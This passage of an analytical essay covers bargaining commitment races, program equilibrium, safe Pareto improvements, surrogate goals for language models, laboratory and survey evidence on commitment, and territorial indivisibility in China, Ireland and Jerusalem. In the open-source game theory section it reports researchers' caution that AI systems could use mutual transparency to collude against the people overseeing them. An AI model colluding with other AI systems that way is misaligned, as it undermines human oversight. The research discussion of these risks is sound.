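In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side the share that the other considers fair for it. In the example, the first agent gets 11 rather than 10, and the second gets 12 rather than 11. In the previous section's conflict between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the two sides would lose only $4.87 under this rule instead of the whole $100.

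One objection to Armstrong's rule is that an agent's idea of fairness affects only the other side's share. An agent loses nothing by saying that the other deserves very little, so even slight spite could ruin the arrangement. Under Yudkowsky's lists, both sides lose from a skewed claim. Another commenter argued that if both agents choose their penalties well, the penalties shrink almost to nothing and the result approaches Armstrong's.

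Neither proposal provides a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky says he is assuming a "magical solution" to that problem and asking how to use it.

Both proposals also depend on intermediate deals, which a real threshold rules out. If A regards $79 as worse than nothing, it won't accept a deal that gives it $50, gives B $20 and discards the rest. Unless B can penalize A in some other way, it can make the demand unprofitable only by refusing at random. Even if A sincerely believes it deserves $80 and neither side is trying to exploit the other, they will fail to agree 40% of the time at the rate in the table.

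### The 2025 compromise proposal

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tries to make early binding safe. Its author argues that agents don't need to rush, because they can think for as long as they like about what to commit to, provided they decide before working out what the other side has committed to. Since neither knows the other's demand, each has reason to choose one that will probably be compatible with it, such as slightly less than half.

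If the demands overlap, both sides follow a rule that limits the damage. In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These second penalties shrink both shares, which triggers further penalties, until each side has 47% and they have lost 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

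The second penalty is there to discourage gambling. If each side only cut the other back to 49%, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone who asked for just 30%, and still get 49% from everyone else.

The rule works only for small overlaps. If both sides demand *d* percent of the pie, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. Each side gets 20% when both demand 60%, and nothing when both demand two-thirds or more, so two agents that each insist on 80% would still destroy the whole pie.

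Within days, the author had doubts. In a note dated April 13, the author wrote that the solution depends on both sides thinking clearly without accidentally imagining each other too accurately, and gave it a 75% chance of working. By April 16, the author had found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent that has committed to a moderate share could add an exception under which it yields to a rock with an ultimatum if the other side became a rock before learning of the exception.

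The exception seems to have no downside. In the $80 game, it earns the agent $20 from each such opponent, and it can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes anyone who becomes one in response to it. But if many agents reason this way, binding oneself early and in ignorance becomes an advantage, and the race to do so may return. The author still thinks the penalty rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but no longer claims that avoiding the other side's influence is easy. The author also thinks the commenter who wrote about rocks may be right that refusals can deter even simple opponents, if those opponents' decisions rest on reasoning that both sides share.

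### Programs that read each other

Two parties could also make their commitments depend on each other. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts for its owner. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the $80 game, A could submit a program that stays flexible if B's program is identical and otherwise insists on $80. If B submits the same program, each gets $50. If B submits anything else, B gets at most $20, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. The even split is now stable, unlike in the original game.

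Requiring identical programs is fragile, because even a different variable name would break the deal. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

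*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate with each other if the allowed length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. They can do this because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

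These results assume that each program can read the other exactly. In simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas where programs had only partial information, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. They caution that AI systems could use the same transparency to collude against the people overseeing them.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests a less demanding approach, in which language models interpret the other side's code without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability by asking models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models were less accurate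 on programs that act at random, which is a drawback for anyone who wants others to recognise a policy of random refusal.

Even perfect transparency doesn't settle which programs the parties should submit. Many unequal splits can be stable in the same way as the even one, so the parties have to agree on a split or guess. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how they can guess wrong, using an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and they get nothing if they don't meet. If each expects the other's program to give way to one that always insists on its owner's favorite slot, both submit programs that always insist, and they don't meet.

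### A delay before commitments bind

A proposed protocol called Boomerang is meant to prevent such clashes by giving the parties time to reconsider. They register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. By default, only the party that registered later may make its decision depend on what the other decides.

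Suppose A registers a demand for $80, and a second later B also registers a demand for $80 without having seen A's. B can then submit the sealed instruction "withdraw if A keeps its demand". If A keeps its demand, A gets $80 and B gets $20, instead of both getting nothing.

The decisions stay sealed so that neither party can prove early that it won't withdraw. Otherwise, the parties would race to finalise their decisions. An optional rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on a new offer from the later one, in case they find a deal that both prefer. The $80 game has no such deal, because the 80-20 split already uses the whole stake.

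The protocol prevents the clash but doesn't remove A's advantage, since the first to register still gets $80. B may also refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for toughness. A party might leak its decision through a trusted intermediary, or commit itself somewhere else. The protocol's designer thinks the hardest part is getting everyone to use the same system.

An agent can commit outside the protocol by changing its own preferences. If A and B have both adopted real thresholds of $80, neither will want to withdraw during the delay. So the protocol would have to cover the rewriting itself, and the authority would need to detect it.

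### Making clashes less harmful

The parties could instead agree in advance on what happens if they clash, but they may disagree about what would happen without the agreement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must decide whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would have played Chicken. In the $80 game, if A and B each expect the other to give way, each expects $80, so no division of $100 will satisfy both.

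In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to get around this. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one is an agreement that does this whatever the parties would otherwise have done, so they don't have to agree on what that was. For example, they could agree to replace a war with the kind of lottery described earlier.

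Reducing the loss when both parties bind themselves can leave both worse off, because it can encourage binding. Suppose A and B arrange to keep $10 each when both have bound themselves. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each now binds itself 75% of the time instead of 60%, and expects $27.50 instead of $32. A safe improvement must therefore leave the parties' incentives unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this with what they call token games. Applied to the $80 game, one of their schemes works as follows:

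1. A and B agree to make their choices on paper instead of really binding themselves. Each will secretly write "bind" or "flexible", and they will reveal the papers together.
2. If at most one of them writes "bind", they will divide the $100 as in the original game.
3. If both write "bind", they will still collect the $100 but hand it all to an outsider, who has bought the right to it beforehand.

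If both write "bind", neither gets any of the stake, as in a real clash, so neither has a new reason to write it. An outsider who expects both to write "bind" 36% of the time should be willing to pay up to $36 for the right to the stake when they do. If the outsider pays $36, A and B keep $18 each whatever they write, and each now expects $50 in total instead of $32.

The scheme depends on the parties choosing on paper as they would have in the real game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the buyer must not influence these choices, and that the parties must make no other commitments before the sale and learn nothing about each other from the price. An escrow account can keep the price hidden until the parties have chosen.

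Token games don't require anyone to verify the other side's preferences. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), the same researchers use only promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do, so a court or the parties' concern for their reputations could enforce them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, in which the parties send representatives with altered utility functions, requires each side to be able to verify what the other's representative wants.

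Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, and they also have to be believable. Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent minds this as much as a real attack. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Simply describing the goal in the prompt worked much less well than additional training or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, a model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

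DiGiovanni and colleagues build the improvement into the programs. Each program first works out the result if both follow their default instructions. If that result is wasteful and both programs name the same better outcome, they choose that outcome instead. In the scheduling example, they could meet in slot 3. The programs must be able to read each other exactly and recognise that the other is designed to renegotiate.

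DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent loses no leverage by being willing to renegotiate, if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing. They also show that, with a more flexible procedure and similar assumptions, each side can secure at least the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is $20 in the $80 game.

However, the proof takes the parties' beliefs about each other as given. If everyone came to expect $20 after a clash, nobody would have a reason to stay flexible, since giving way also pays $20. If both then bound themselves, each might get only that $20 minimum instead of the $32 it could expect before. Token games avoid this because they change the payoffs without changing the incentives.

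The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to choose. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common. But payments tended to make it harder to choose among them, because the players could argue over how to divide the gain.

Like Boomerang, these agreements protect both sides from clashes without removing the advantage of binding. If only A writes "bind" on its paper, A gets $80 plus its $18 from the sale, while B gets $38. The parties also have to make these agreements before they change themselves, because two agents that have already adopted real thresholds of $80 can't go back and make that choice on paper.

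## Experiments with people

The models so far mostly assume that a bargainer will use whatever leverage it can get. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on people in two ways. Economists give bargainers a device that holds them to a demand and observe how they use it when dividing money. Psychologists and anthropologists ask people in real conflicts about things they already refuse to trade.

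Neither laboratory experiments nor surveys let people choose new preferences. A laboratory subject who commits to a minimum would still like the money from a smaller offer, but the software rejects it. A survey respondent may really prefer no deal to a compromise, but already had that preference before the survey.

### A commitment that never fails

Chlass and Miettinen compared one-sided and two-sided binding in the same laboratory. Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, divided 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. One student, the proposer, offered a split, and the other, the responder, could accept or reject it. If the responder rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair earned 10 euros more in total by agreeing.

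The researchers ran three versions of the ultimatum game, with 96 students in each. In the plain version, responders set the least they would accept, and proposers made their offers without seeing it. In the second, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the computer showed to the proposer and then enforced. In the third, both players could commit at the same time, and they got the no-deal payoffs if their commitments clashed. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner each round.

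In the plain game, a purely self-interested responder would accept anything, so the proposer should take all 12 euros. If only the responder can commit, they should commit to a minimum of 10. The proposer then gets 2 euros with or without a deal, and the researchers assume that a player who gets the same amount either way will choose the deal. When both can commit, standard theory allows many outcomes, but the proposer gains nothing by committing. It is safer for the proposer to wait, see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, so the responder should again get 10.

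No responder committed to 10 euros. Most committed to about 6 euros, half of the total. By the last round, commitments were still higher than the secret minimums in the plain game, by 2.7 euros when only the responder could commit and by 2.4 euros when both players could. So responders used the device, but much less aggressively than proposers used their own advantage in the plain game, where seven proposers made a total of 39 offers that would have left them with 10 euros or more.

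| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoffs in the last round (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €12, €0 | €5.9, €3.6 |
| Responder only | €2, €10 | €5.7, €5.9 |
| Both | €2, €10 | €6.1, €6.0 |

(The estimates come from a statistical model, which is why the last row adds up to slightly more than 12 euros.)

In theory, the responder's commitment only moves money from one player to the other. In the experiment, however, proposers ended up no worse off. The estimated payoffs in the plain game add up to €9.50, which corresponds to about one failed deal in four. The average offer was €4.80, or 40% of the total. A proposer who keeps €7.20 three times out of four and gets €2 when the deal fails averages €5.90. With commitment, proposers kept only about €6, but by the end they did so almost every time. The responders' gain therefore came almost entirely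 from deals that would otherwise have failed.

This makes it harder to attribute the gain to binding itself. In the plain game, the proposer has to guess the responder's minimum. A commitment removes the guesswork and also holds the responder to the demand. No version let responders announce a minimum that they could later lower, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Why responders asked for half

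Some restraint makes sense even for a selfish responder, because a proposer who refuses a larger demand out of spite gives up less money, as in the $100 example. If a demand for 6 is certain to succeed, demanding 9 earns more on average only if proposers accept it more than two-thirds of the time. Nobody demanded 10, so we don't know how often proposers would have accepted that.

Chlass and Miettinen consider four explanations. A dislike of unequal outcomes would account for the fairly generous offers in the plain game. But it doesn't explain why proposers in that game asked for much more than half while responders who alone could commit did not, even though the two had almost the same power. A model of noisy choice, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, fits the version where only responders commit. It fails when both can commit, because it implies that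 proposers will commit to less than responders do, and by the last round the two groups' commitments were indistinguishable.

The two explanations that fit best both concern the options that one player leaves the other. The first is reciprocity, where players respond with spite if the other rules out their best outcomes and with some goodwill if the other leaves an even split available. The second is a concern for equal opportunity, where players with more freedom to choose feel they should compensate those with less. In a test of moral reasoning that the students took after the bargaining, reasoning based on equal rights correlated with the behaviour that the second explanation predicts. This is only a correlation, and the data don't clearly favour either explanation.

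Either would hurt a bargainer who makes a stake indivisible, since refusing anything less than the whole leaves the other side almost no options. A person in B's position might then reject the demand even if doing so left them worse off.

When both players could commit, proposers committed too, though under the refined theory they shouldn't. Some commitments clashed in the early rounds. By the end, nearly everyone committed to 5 or 6 euros, and almost no pair reached an impasse because of a clash. Nash's rule would have given the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5, because only the proposer has a fallback. Most players seem to have ignored the fallback and aimed for 6 each.

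Ellingsen's result that evolution can favour agents that insist on exactly half makes this outcome less surprising. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) also gives it some support by finding equilibria in repeated bargaining where patient players commit to half in almost every period. So people who can all bind themselves don't necessarily end up in a standoff. But these students had 16 rounds to learn what others would do, and an even split of cash is easy to recognise. Agents in a commitment race would bind themselves before they had such experience, and possibly over a stake where "half" has no obvious meaning.

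The stakes were also small, with median earnings of 11 euros for the session. The researchers gave the students a device that never failed, so nobody had to think of the tactic, pay for it or persuade a doubtful opponent. The experiment therefore shows how people use a binding, but provides little evidence about whether they would seek one out.

### Choosing how firmly to commit

Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, got closer to that question by letting responders choose the strength of their commitment. Each responder announced a minimum and set a penalty for accepting less. As with the house buyer's forfeit, a small penalty makes the commitment weak. If a responder demands at least $60 out of $100 but sets a penalty of $20, the proposer only has to offer a little over $20.

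Fewer than 40% of responders set a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers who faced such a penalty were more likely to give in and offered more. Responders pay the penalty only if they back down, so many of them seem to have passed up free leverage.

Responders who chose weak commitments may have wanted a way out in case the proposer was stubborn too. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. These responders could demand the rest without fear of a clash. The results suggested that keeping more deals possible was not the main reason for choosing weak commitments. Women and responders who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose weak commitments.

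Inexperience may be part of the answer. In *The bargaining power of commitment*, subjects could announce their actions before playing a version of Chicken in which one player moves after the other. In the first period, they didn't realise that a commitment gave them bargaining power. With repetition, they learned that threats could raise their payoffs. Some learned to lie about what they would do, and lost bargaining power as a result. The responders in Jena used their commitments from the first round, perhaps because a computer enforced them, so nobody had to trust a stranger.

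Commitment may also do less harm among people than in theory when the parties know little about each other. In a model by Konrad and Thum, two parties negotiate over paying for something that benefits both, and each privately knows its own cost of contributing. If one commits in advance, they are less likely to agree. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) reports a laboratory test of this prediction. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people who cared about something besides their own payoff. The effect may still exist, but the result fits other evidence that fairness and similar motives weaken both the benefits and the dangers of commitment.

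### Delegates and stubborn reputations

Schelling's buyer could send an agent with fixed instructions instead of signing a bet. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, tested delegation in an ultimatum game and found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they chose to or had to. Commitment can't explain this, because the proposer's offer is already final, whoever makes it. Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that delegation has some other advantage. Possibly responders find it harder to take offence at an offer from an intermediary.

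According to Chlass and Miettinen's summary of the study, delegates helped whichever side sent them when the other side could observe the delegates' incentives. But a responder whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A hidden binding can therefore hurt the side that makes it, since the other side may expect an agent it can't inspect to accept less than the principal would.

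Bargainers can also try to gain from stubbornness without any device. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports experiments based on a 2000 model by Abreu and Gul, in which ordinary players have reason to imitate obstinate ones. The researchers introduced obstinate types into the game, and many subjects copied their demands. Others opened with a demand low enough to give an obstinate opponent what it demanded.

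So people do pretend to be stubborn when stubborn types are around. Subjects made aggressive demands more often than the model implies, and they took longer to agree.

These results are far from the even splits in Jena, possibly because these subjects could still give way after a tough opening, while a commitment in Jena was final. Overreaching is similarly tempting in Crawford's model, where a party whose commitment fails can back down and take what is left. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, people are more cautious with a commitment they know will last than with one they can still escape.

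### What happens when someone offers money

A threshold preference has to resist payment as well as division, or the other side can buy back the difference. Laboratory devices don't test this, because participants don't become attached to the sums they bargain over. The clearest evidence comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

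All of the respondents opposed the compromises. Some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. Among the settlers, 46% said this about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% said it about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five of the refugees said it about the right of return.

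Each respondent reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in exchange for peace, without taking in any refugees. The second version was the same except that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

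Adding a material benefit to the deal made opponents who weren't absolutists less hostile, but it made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition. Some versions offered a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and absolutists in all three populations still reacted worse to the deal with the added benefit than to the deal alone.

The third kind of deal had the opposite effect. When the other side also gave up something sacred, absolutists were less outraged. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter of what they were under the basic deal. Among refugees, the odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. Ginges and colleagues had designed these concessions to have no practical value, and respondents who read about them were no more confident that the deal would work. (A formal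 renunciation of a claim might still have some practical value, by making it harder to revive later.)

In a June 2006 interview with the researchers, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for the events of 1948, his side could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. An apology would make no difference in most of the models above, but here it is a condition for starting to bargain.

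Such values would appeal to a party seeking leverage, because the absolutists refuse compensation and become more hostile when even asked for their price, so an opponent takes a risk by looking for one. But if A gave itself such values, it might also become willing to settle for symbolic concessions. Suppose B offers a solemn apology and A accepts a smaller share of the land in return. The apology is worth nothing by A's original preferences, so B would have found a side payment that is easy for it to make and that A never wanted.

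The survey recorded stated attitudes towards deals that nobody could actually sign. Respondents might also have wanted to look immovable, since politicians read polls. Random assignment makes this less likely to explain the result, because respondents who saw the deal with the payment did not see it without the payment. They could still have feigned extra anger when money was mentioned. The survey also doesn't show how anyone came to hold these values, so we can't tell from it whether any of them began as a tactic.

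### Whether sacred values hold under pressure

Earlier laboratory work had suggested that sacred values are easy to shift. Participants, mostly North American students, were outraged by proposed trade-offs but changed their positions fairly readily, which led some psychologists to call the values "pseudosacred". Tenbrunsel and colleagues ran negotiations over logging whose results also support this view, since appeals to principle seemed to increase the number of failed deals only when both sides had a good alternative to a deal.

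The two findings don't really contradict each other, because Tenbrunsel and colleagues changed what the parties would get without a deal, while Ginges and colleagues changed what they would get from one. Ginges and colleagues conclude that raising either the benefits of compromise or the costs of refusal may backfire, but their experiments tested only benefits. Someone insulted by a bribe might still give way when refusing becomes unbearable.

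The participants were also very different. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast random surveys of people in the conflict with the usual recruitment of American college students. A student who reads a paragraph about a sacred forest can stop caring about it when the session ends, but for settlers the issue was whether they might have to leave their homes.

The best hint of how such values fare under pressure is anecdotal. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general whom the researchers also interviewed in June 2006, argued that refusing to recognise Israel must be a core value for Hamas, because it would not otherwise endure an international boycott, leave government workers unpaid and risk the assassination of its leaders. But a party that had successfully bound itself to a position for leverage would endure the same hardships once the other side refused to yield, so enduring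 them shows that the position is firm but not how it began.

### Sacred values with no religious past

Newly sacred values are closer to deliberately created indivisibility than old ones, because the stake must once have been easier to trade. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran writes that material offers backfire for religious values such as Jerusalem or Islamic law, and also for values that initially had no religious meaning, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability and the Palestinian refugees' right of return.

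So people can refuse compensation for a stake that has no ancient tradition behind it. In principle, then, someone could create such values on purpose, but this doesn't show that anyone deliberately created these particular ones, or won better terms by doing so. Values may also harden without anyone planning it. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* points to social exclusion as one cause, since it can drive people who strongly identify with a group to more extreme behaviour on the group's behalf.

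The same paper describes sacred values as highly stable and hard for others to influence. That would make them a strong but dangerous form of commitment. A leader who encouraged such a value to gain an edge in one negotiation might be unable to reverse it in the next, even if a good offer came along.

How much room such values leave for a deal depends partly on who is asked and what the deal contains. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible peace agreements. Both groups preferred 55 of them, about a fifth, to the status quo. The deals they liked most let everyone travel freely and visit the holy sites, freed prisoners, and recognised Israel as the Jewish nation state. Both groups generally valued deals with these elements more than deals built around an independent Palestinian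 state with territorial gains.

Some deals were therefore acceptable to both populations, even though many people on each side say they would refuse to trade land or rights at any price. Both sides can also have full access to a holy site without dividing it. But these are the preferences of whole groups, and absolutists may still fight a deal that their population prefers on balance. Exposure to violence made the prospects for a deal worse, so a minority willing to use violence could also shrink the set of deals that everyone else would accept.

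## Evidence from territorial disputes

The surveys in the West Bank and Gaza did not establish where people's refusals came from. Political scientists have searched newspapers, laws and speeches for evidence that leaders encourage such refusals to strengthen their bargaining position. They largely agree that politics can make land indivisible, but disagree about whether leaders intend this.

### A claim that ties a leader's hands

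*Intractable Territorial Conflicts and the Strategic Social Construction of Indivisible National Homelands* (Henripin, 2014) argues that leaders sometimes make territory indivisible on purpose. Nationalist feeling about land can make even a slight retreat too dangerous for a leader to consider. Observers often blame this feeling for deadlock, but Henripin argues that it also helps leaders in negotiations, so they may have reason to stir it up through propaganda and schools. He calls this tactic an "indivisibility claim". It resembles Schelling's example of union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, which makes it harder for the leaders to back down.

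The leaders' own view of the land needn't change. Suppose settling a dispute over a province is worth 20 to them, while a war over it is worth −40. They settle if the public is calm, but if they have taught the public that the province is part of the nation, settling also loses them support. Once that loss is greater than 60, they would rather fight, even though they still think the war would be a disaster for the country. An opponent that dreads the war even more may then give up the province, but one that doesn't will fight.

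Henripin, who also presents the theory as a game-theoretic model, therefore describes many of these claims as a calculated gamble. They can prevent a war by making clear the least each side would accept. An opponent that doesn't know this may offer too little and start a war by mistake, and a loud national campaign makes that less likely. The commitments in the Jena experiment helped proposers in a similar way. But a claim can also remove the whole bargaining range and start an escalation that neither side can easily stop.

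A homeland claim is also harder to adjust than a threshold preference. In the fight example, A did best by demanding just less than B's limit. A government can't easily teach schoolchildren that exactly four-fifths of a province is sacred, so it will tend to claim the whole province, which is the demand most likely to lead to a fight.

### Where China kept quiet

Henripin tests the theory on China, using field research and Communist Party-controlled newspapers published from 1946 to 2013. After 1949, the new government said it had to recover all of the country's "lost territories". It repeatedly stirred up nationalist feeling about Taiwan and Tibet, and Henripin thinks it did this to strengthen its bargaining position. But its newspapers published remarkably little about the loss of Outer Mongolia, then a Soviet satellite, although Henripin believes Beijing wanted it just as much. He thinks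 the government held back because public anger over Mongolia might have pushed Chinese leaders into a very damaging conflict with the Soviet Union, their patron.

Mongolia matters more to the argument than Taiwan or Tibet. A government might campaign over Taiwan to gain leverage, to rally people behind the party, or because it sincerely thinks the island is part of the nation, and the newspaper coverage would look the same in each case. If sincere attachment alone determined the coverage, the papers should have campaigned over Mongolia too. That they did not suggests that leaders knew a campaign could bind them and avoided one where that would be dangerous.

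They may also have wanted to avoid offending an ally. Moscow would have resented a campaign over Mongolia even if no Chinese reader had cared about it. The two explanations predict different things for the years after the alliance broke down in the early 1960s, when China had less reason to be polite but a war with the Soviet Union would still have been ruinous. The newspapers Henripin studied cover those decades, so what they printed then is the best test of his explanation.

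The argument also depends on Beijing having wanted Mongolia as much as the other territories. If its leaders had quietly given up on Mongolia, they had no reason to campaign for it.

In a *Pacific Affairs* article on Taiwan, the South China Sea and Bolshoy Ussuriysky, an island on the Russian border, Lai (2025) finds a similar contrast in more recent Chinese policy. Since the 2010s, Chinese officials have pressed their claims to Taiwan and the disputed islands in the South China Sea more assertively. They appeal to the glory of imperial China, to Confucian traditions shared with the Taiwanese, and to the humiliation China suffered under colonial powers. They say much less about the northeastern land that China ceded to Russia, although its loss would fit a story of national humiliation just as well. Lai attributes their restraint to Beijing's wish for stable relations with Russia.

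China's government has more historical grievances than it uses, and it seems to choose among them with the opponent in mind. This supports Henripin only modestly, because both comparisons involve the same country and the same powerful neighbour, and a wish for stable relations could again reflect either fear of being bound or reluctance to give offence.

Chinese leaders haven't usually treated land as indivisible. The political scientist Fravel wrote in 2005 that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often with substantial compromises. He argues that its leaders were more likely to compromise when their rule was under threat at home, for instance from a rebellion. If leaders had aroused the public over all these borders, they should have found it hardest to retreat when they were insecure. Fravel's finding therefore fits Henripin's view that leaders make indivisibility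 claims selectively. But it also offers an explanation of when China compromises that doesn't involve leverage.

### Ulster and Jerusalem

Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, agrees with Henripin that politicians choose their words for advantage and that this can make land indivisible, but she thinks this outcome is usually unintended. Politicians have to explain why their territorial claims are legitimate, and they choose reasons that will win support at home and put pressure on the other side. These reasons appeal to some groups and alienate others, and politicians can end up unable to recognise any legitimacy in the opposing claim. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard says that most of them are only pursuing their own political interests, not trying to start an intractable conflict.

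Her first case, in the chapter *Ulster Will Fight* (2010), is Ireland. In the nineteenth century, all sides regarded shared sovereignty as a legitimate settlement, and Irish nationalists could present Ireland as both a separate nation and a subject of the empire. Liberals and constitutional nationalists were confident their Irish Home Rule bill would pass when they introduced it in April 1912. But no compromise proved possible between then and 1921. British Conservatives would accept Irish self-government only if the north stayed out of it. Irish nationalists saw partition as an attack on the nation's integrity, and Irish parties came to reject any allegiance to the Crown.

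Goddard argues that national and religious identity can't explain the change, because the same identities hadn't led to indivisible claims before. She doesn't think interests explain it either, since the two sides' interests hadn't polarised the way their positions had. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), an earlier article on Ulster, she traces the deadlock to the arguments politicians used as they competed for support over Irish self-rule.

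Her second case is Jerusalem. In the 1930s, the Peel Commission, a British inquiry into the violence in Palestine, recommended partition because it couldn't give either Jews or Arabs everything they wanted. "Half a loaf is better than no bread," it argued in a passage Goddard quotes. Someone without a threshold preference would reason this way, and anyone who wants to make land indivisible has to make such reasoning sound like betrayal.

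Israel annexed the eastern part of Jerusalem in 1967, but Goddard's chapter *Jerusalem, Indivisible* (2009) describes Israeli leaders of the time as willing to divide geographic, religious and even political control of the city. Labor governments offered Jews incentives to settle in certain areas, especially the Old City. Under Likud, settlement spread to traditionally Arab areas and the eastern outskirts, and a 1980 law declared the whole of Jerusalem Israel's capital. By the Camp David talks in 2000, politicians on the left and right had promised to keep the eastern half.

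These steps bound later governments more firmly than speeches could. Negotiators can reinterpret a slogan, but to divide the city they would now have to deal with its new residents and a basic law. A government might also have taken all these steps simply to keep the city, without considering their effect on negotiations.

Elden's review essay *Thinking Territory Politically* criticises Goddard for relying mostly on Western and Israeli views of Jerusalem and for saying too little about where the city begins and ends. The boundaries matter because a party can enlarge the stake as well as refuse to share it. A claim to undivided Jerusalem covers more land if the city includes new suburbs. Ireland raises a similar problem, because Conservatives saw the border as a compromise while nationalists saw it as the injury they were trying to prevent.

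Goddard estimates that the unrest over Ulster killed 3,624 people and injured 40,000 over almost a century. If the politicians who started it wanted leverage, the results were disastrous. But a disastrous result doesn't prove that the outcome was an accident, because the politicians may have taken a deliberate gamble that failed.

### What would separate the two accounts

The best evidence would be private records of what leaders expected before they spoke. Both accounts predict that leaders will discuss how to win public support, but only Henripin's predicts that some will welcome losing their own freedom to compromise. Henripin's account would gain support if minutes showed a minister arguing that an angry public would force the other side to yield, and Goddard's would if they showed that ministers were surprised to find they couldn't retreat.

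The two accounts also differ on when claims should appear. If leaders use claims for leverage abroad, the claims should become rarer as the opponent becomes more dangerous. If claims are a by-product of competition at home, they should become more common when parties are fighting for the same voters, whoever the foreign opponent is. Researchers could compare periods in which only one of these conditions changed. In Henripin's Chinese cases, the opponent varies while the same party stays in power, but we can learn little from them about electoral competition.

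Leaders' later behavior is weaker evidence. In the 1990s, officials again looked for ways to share Jerusalem, by devolving power or by using the city's unclear boundaries. They seem to have been trying to escape a trap, but many of them hadn't made the original claims, and someone who had deliberately bound himself to an excessive demand would also want a way out.

Both accounts may be right about their own cases. A party that controls the newspapers can start a campaign over one territory and keep quiet about another. Politicians who compete for votes have less control, because a rival can always demand more. If so, it should be easier to make a territory indivisible on purpose where one group controls the message, and accidental lock-in should be more common elsewhere.

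Even a government with a large audience can't make people care about whatever land it chooses. *Framing consensus* reports experiments in Israel that gave people different arguments, based on homeland, security, prosperity or settlement, for keeping East Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and the West Bank. How much the public agreed on such claims depended heavily on which argument leaders chose.

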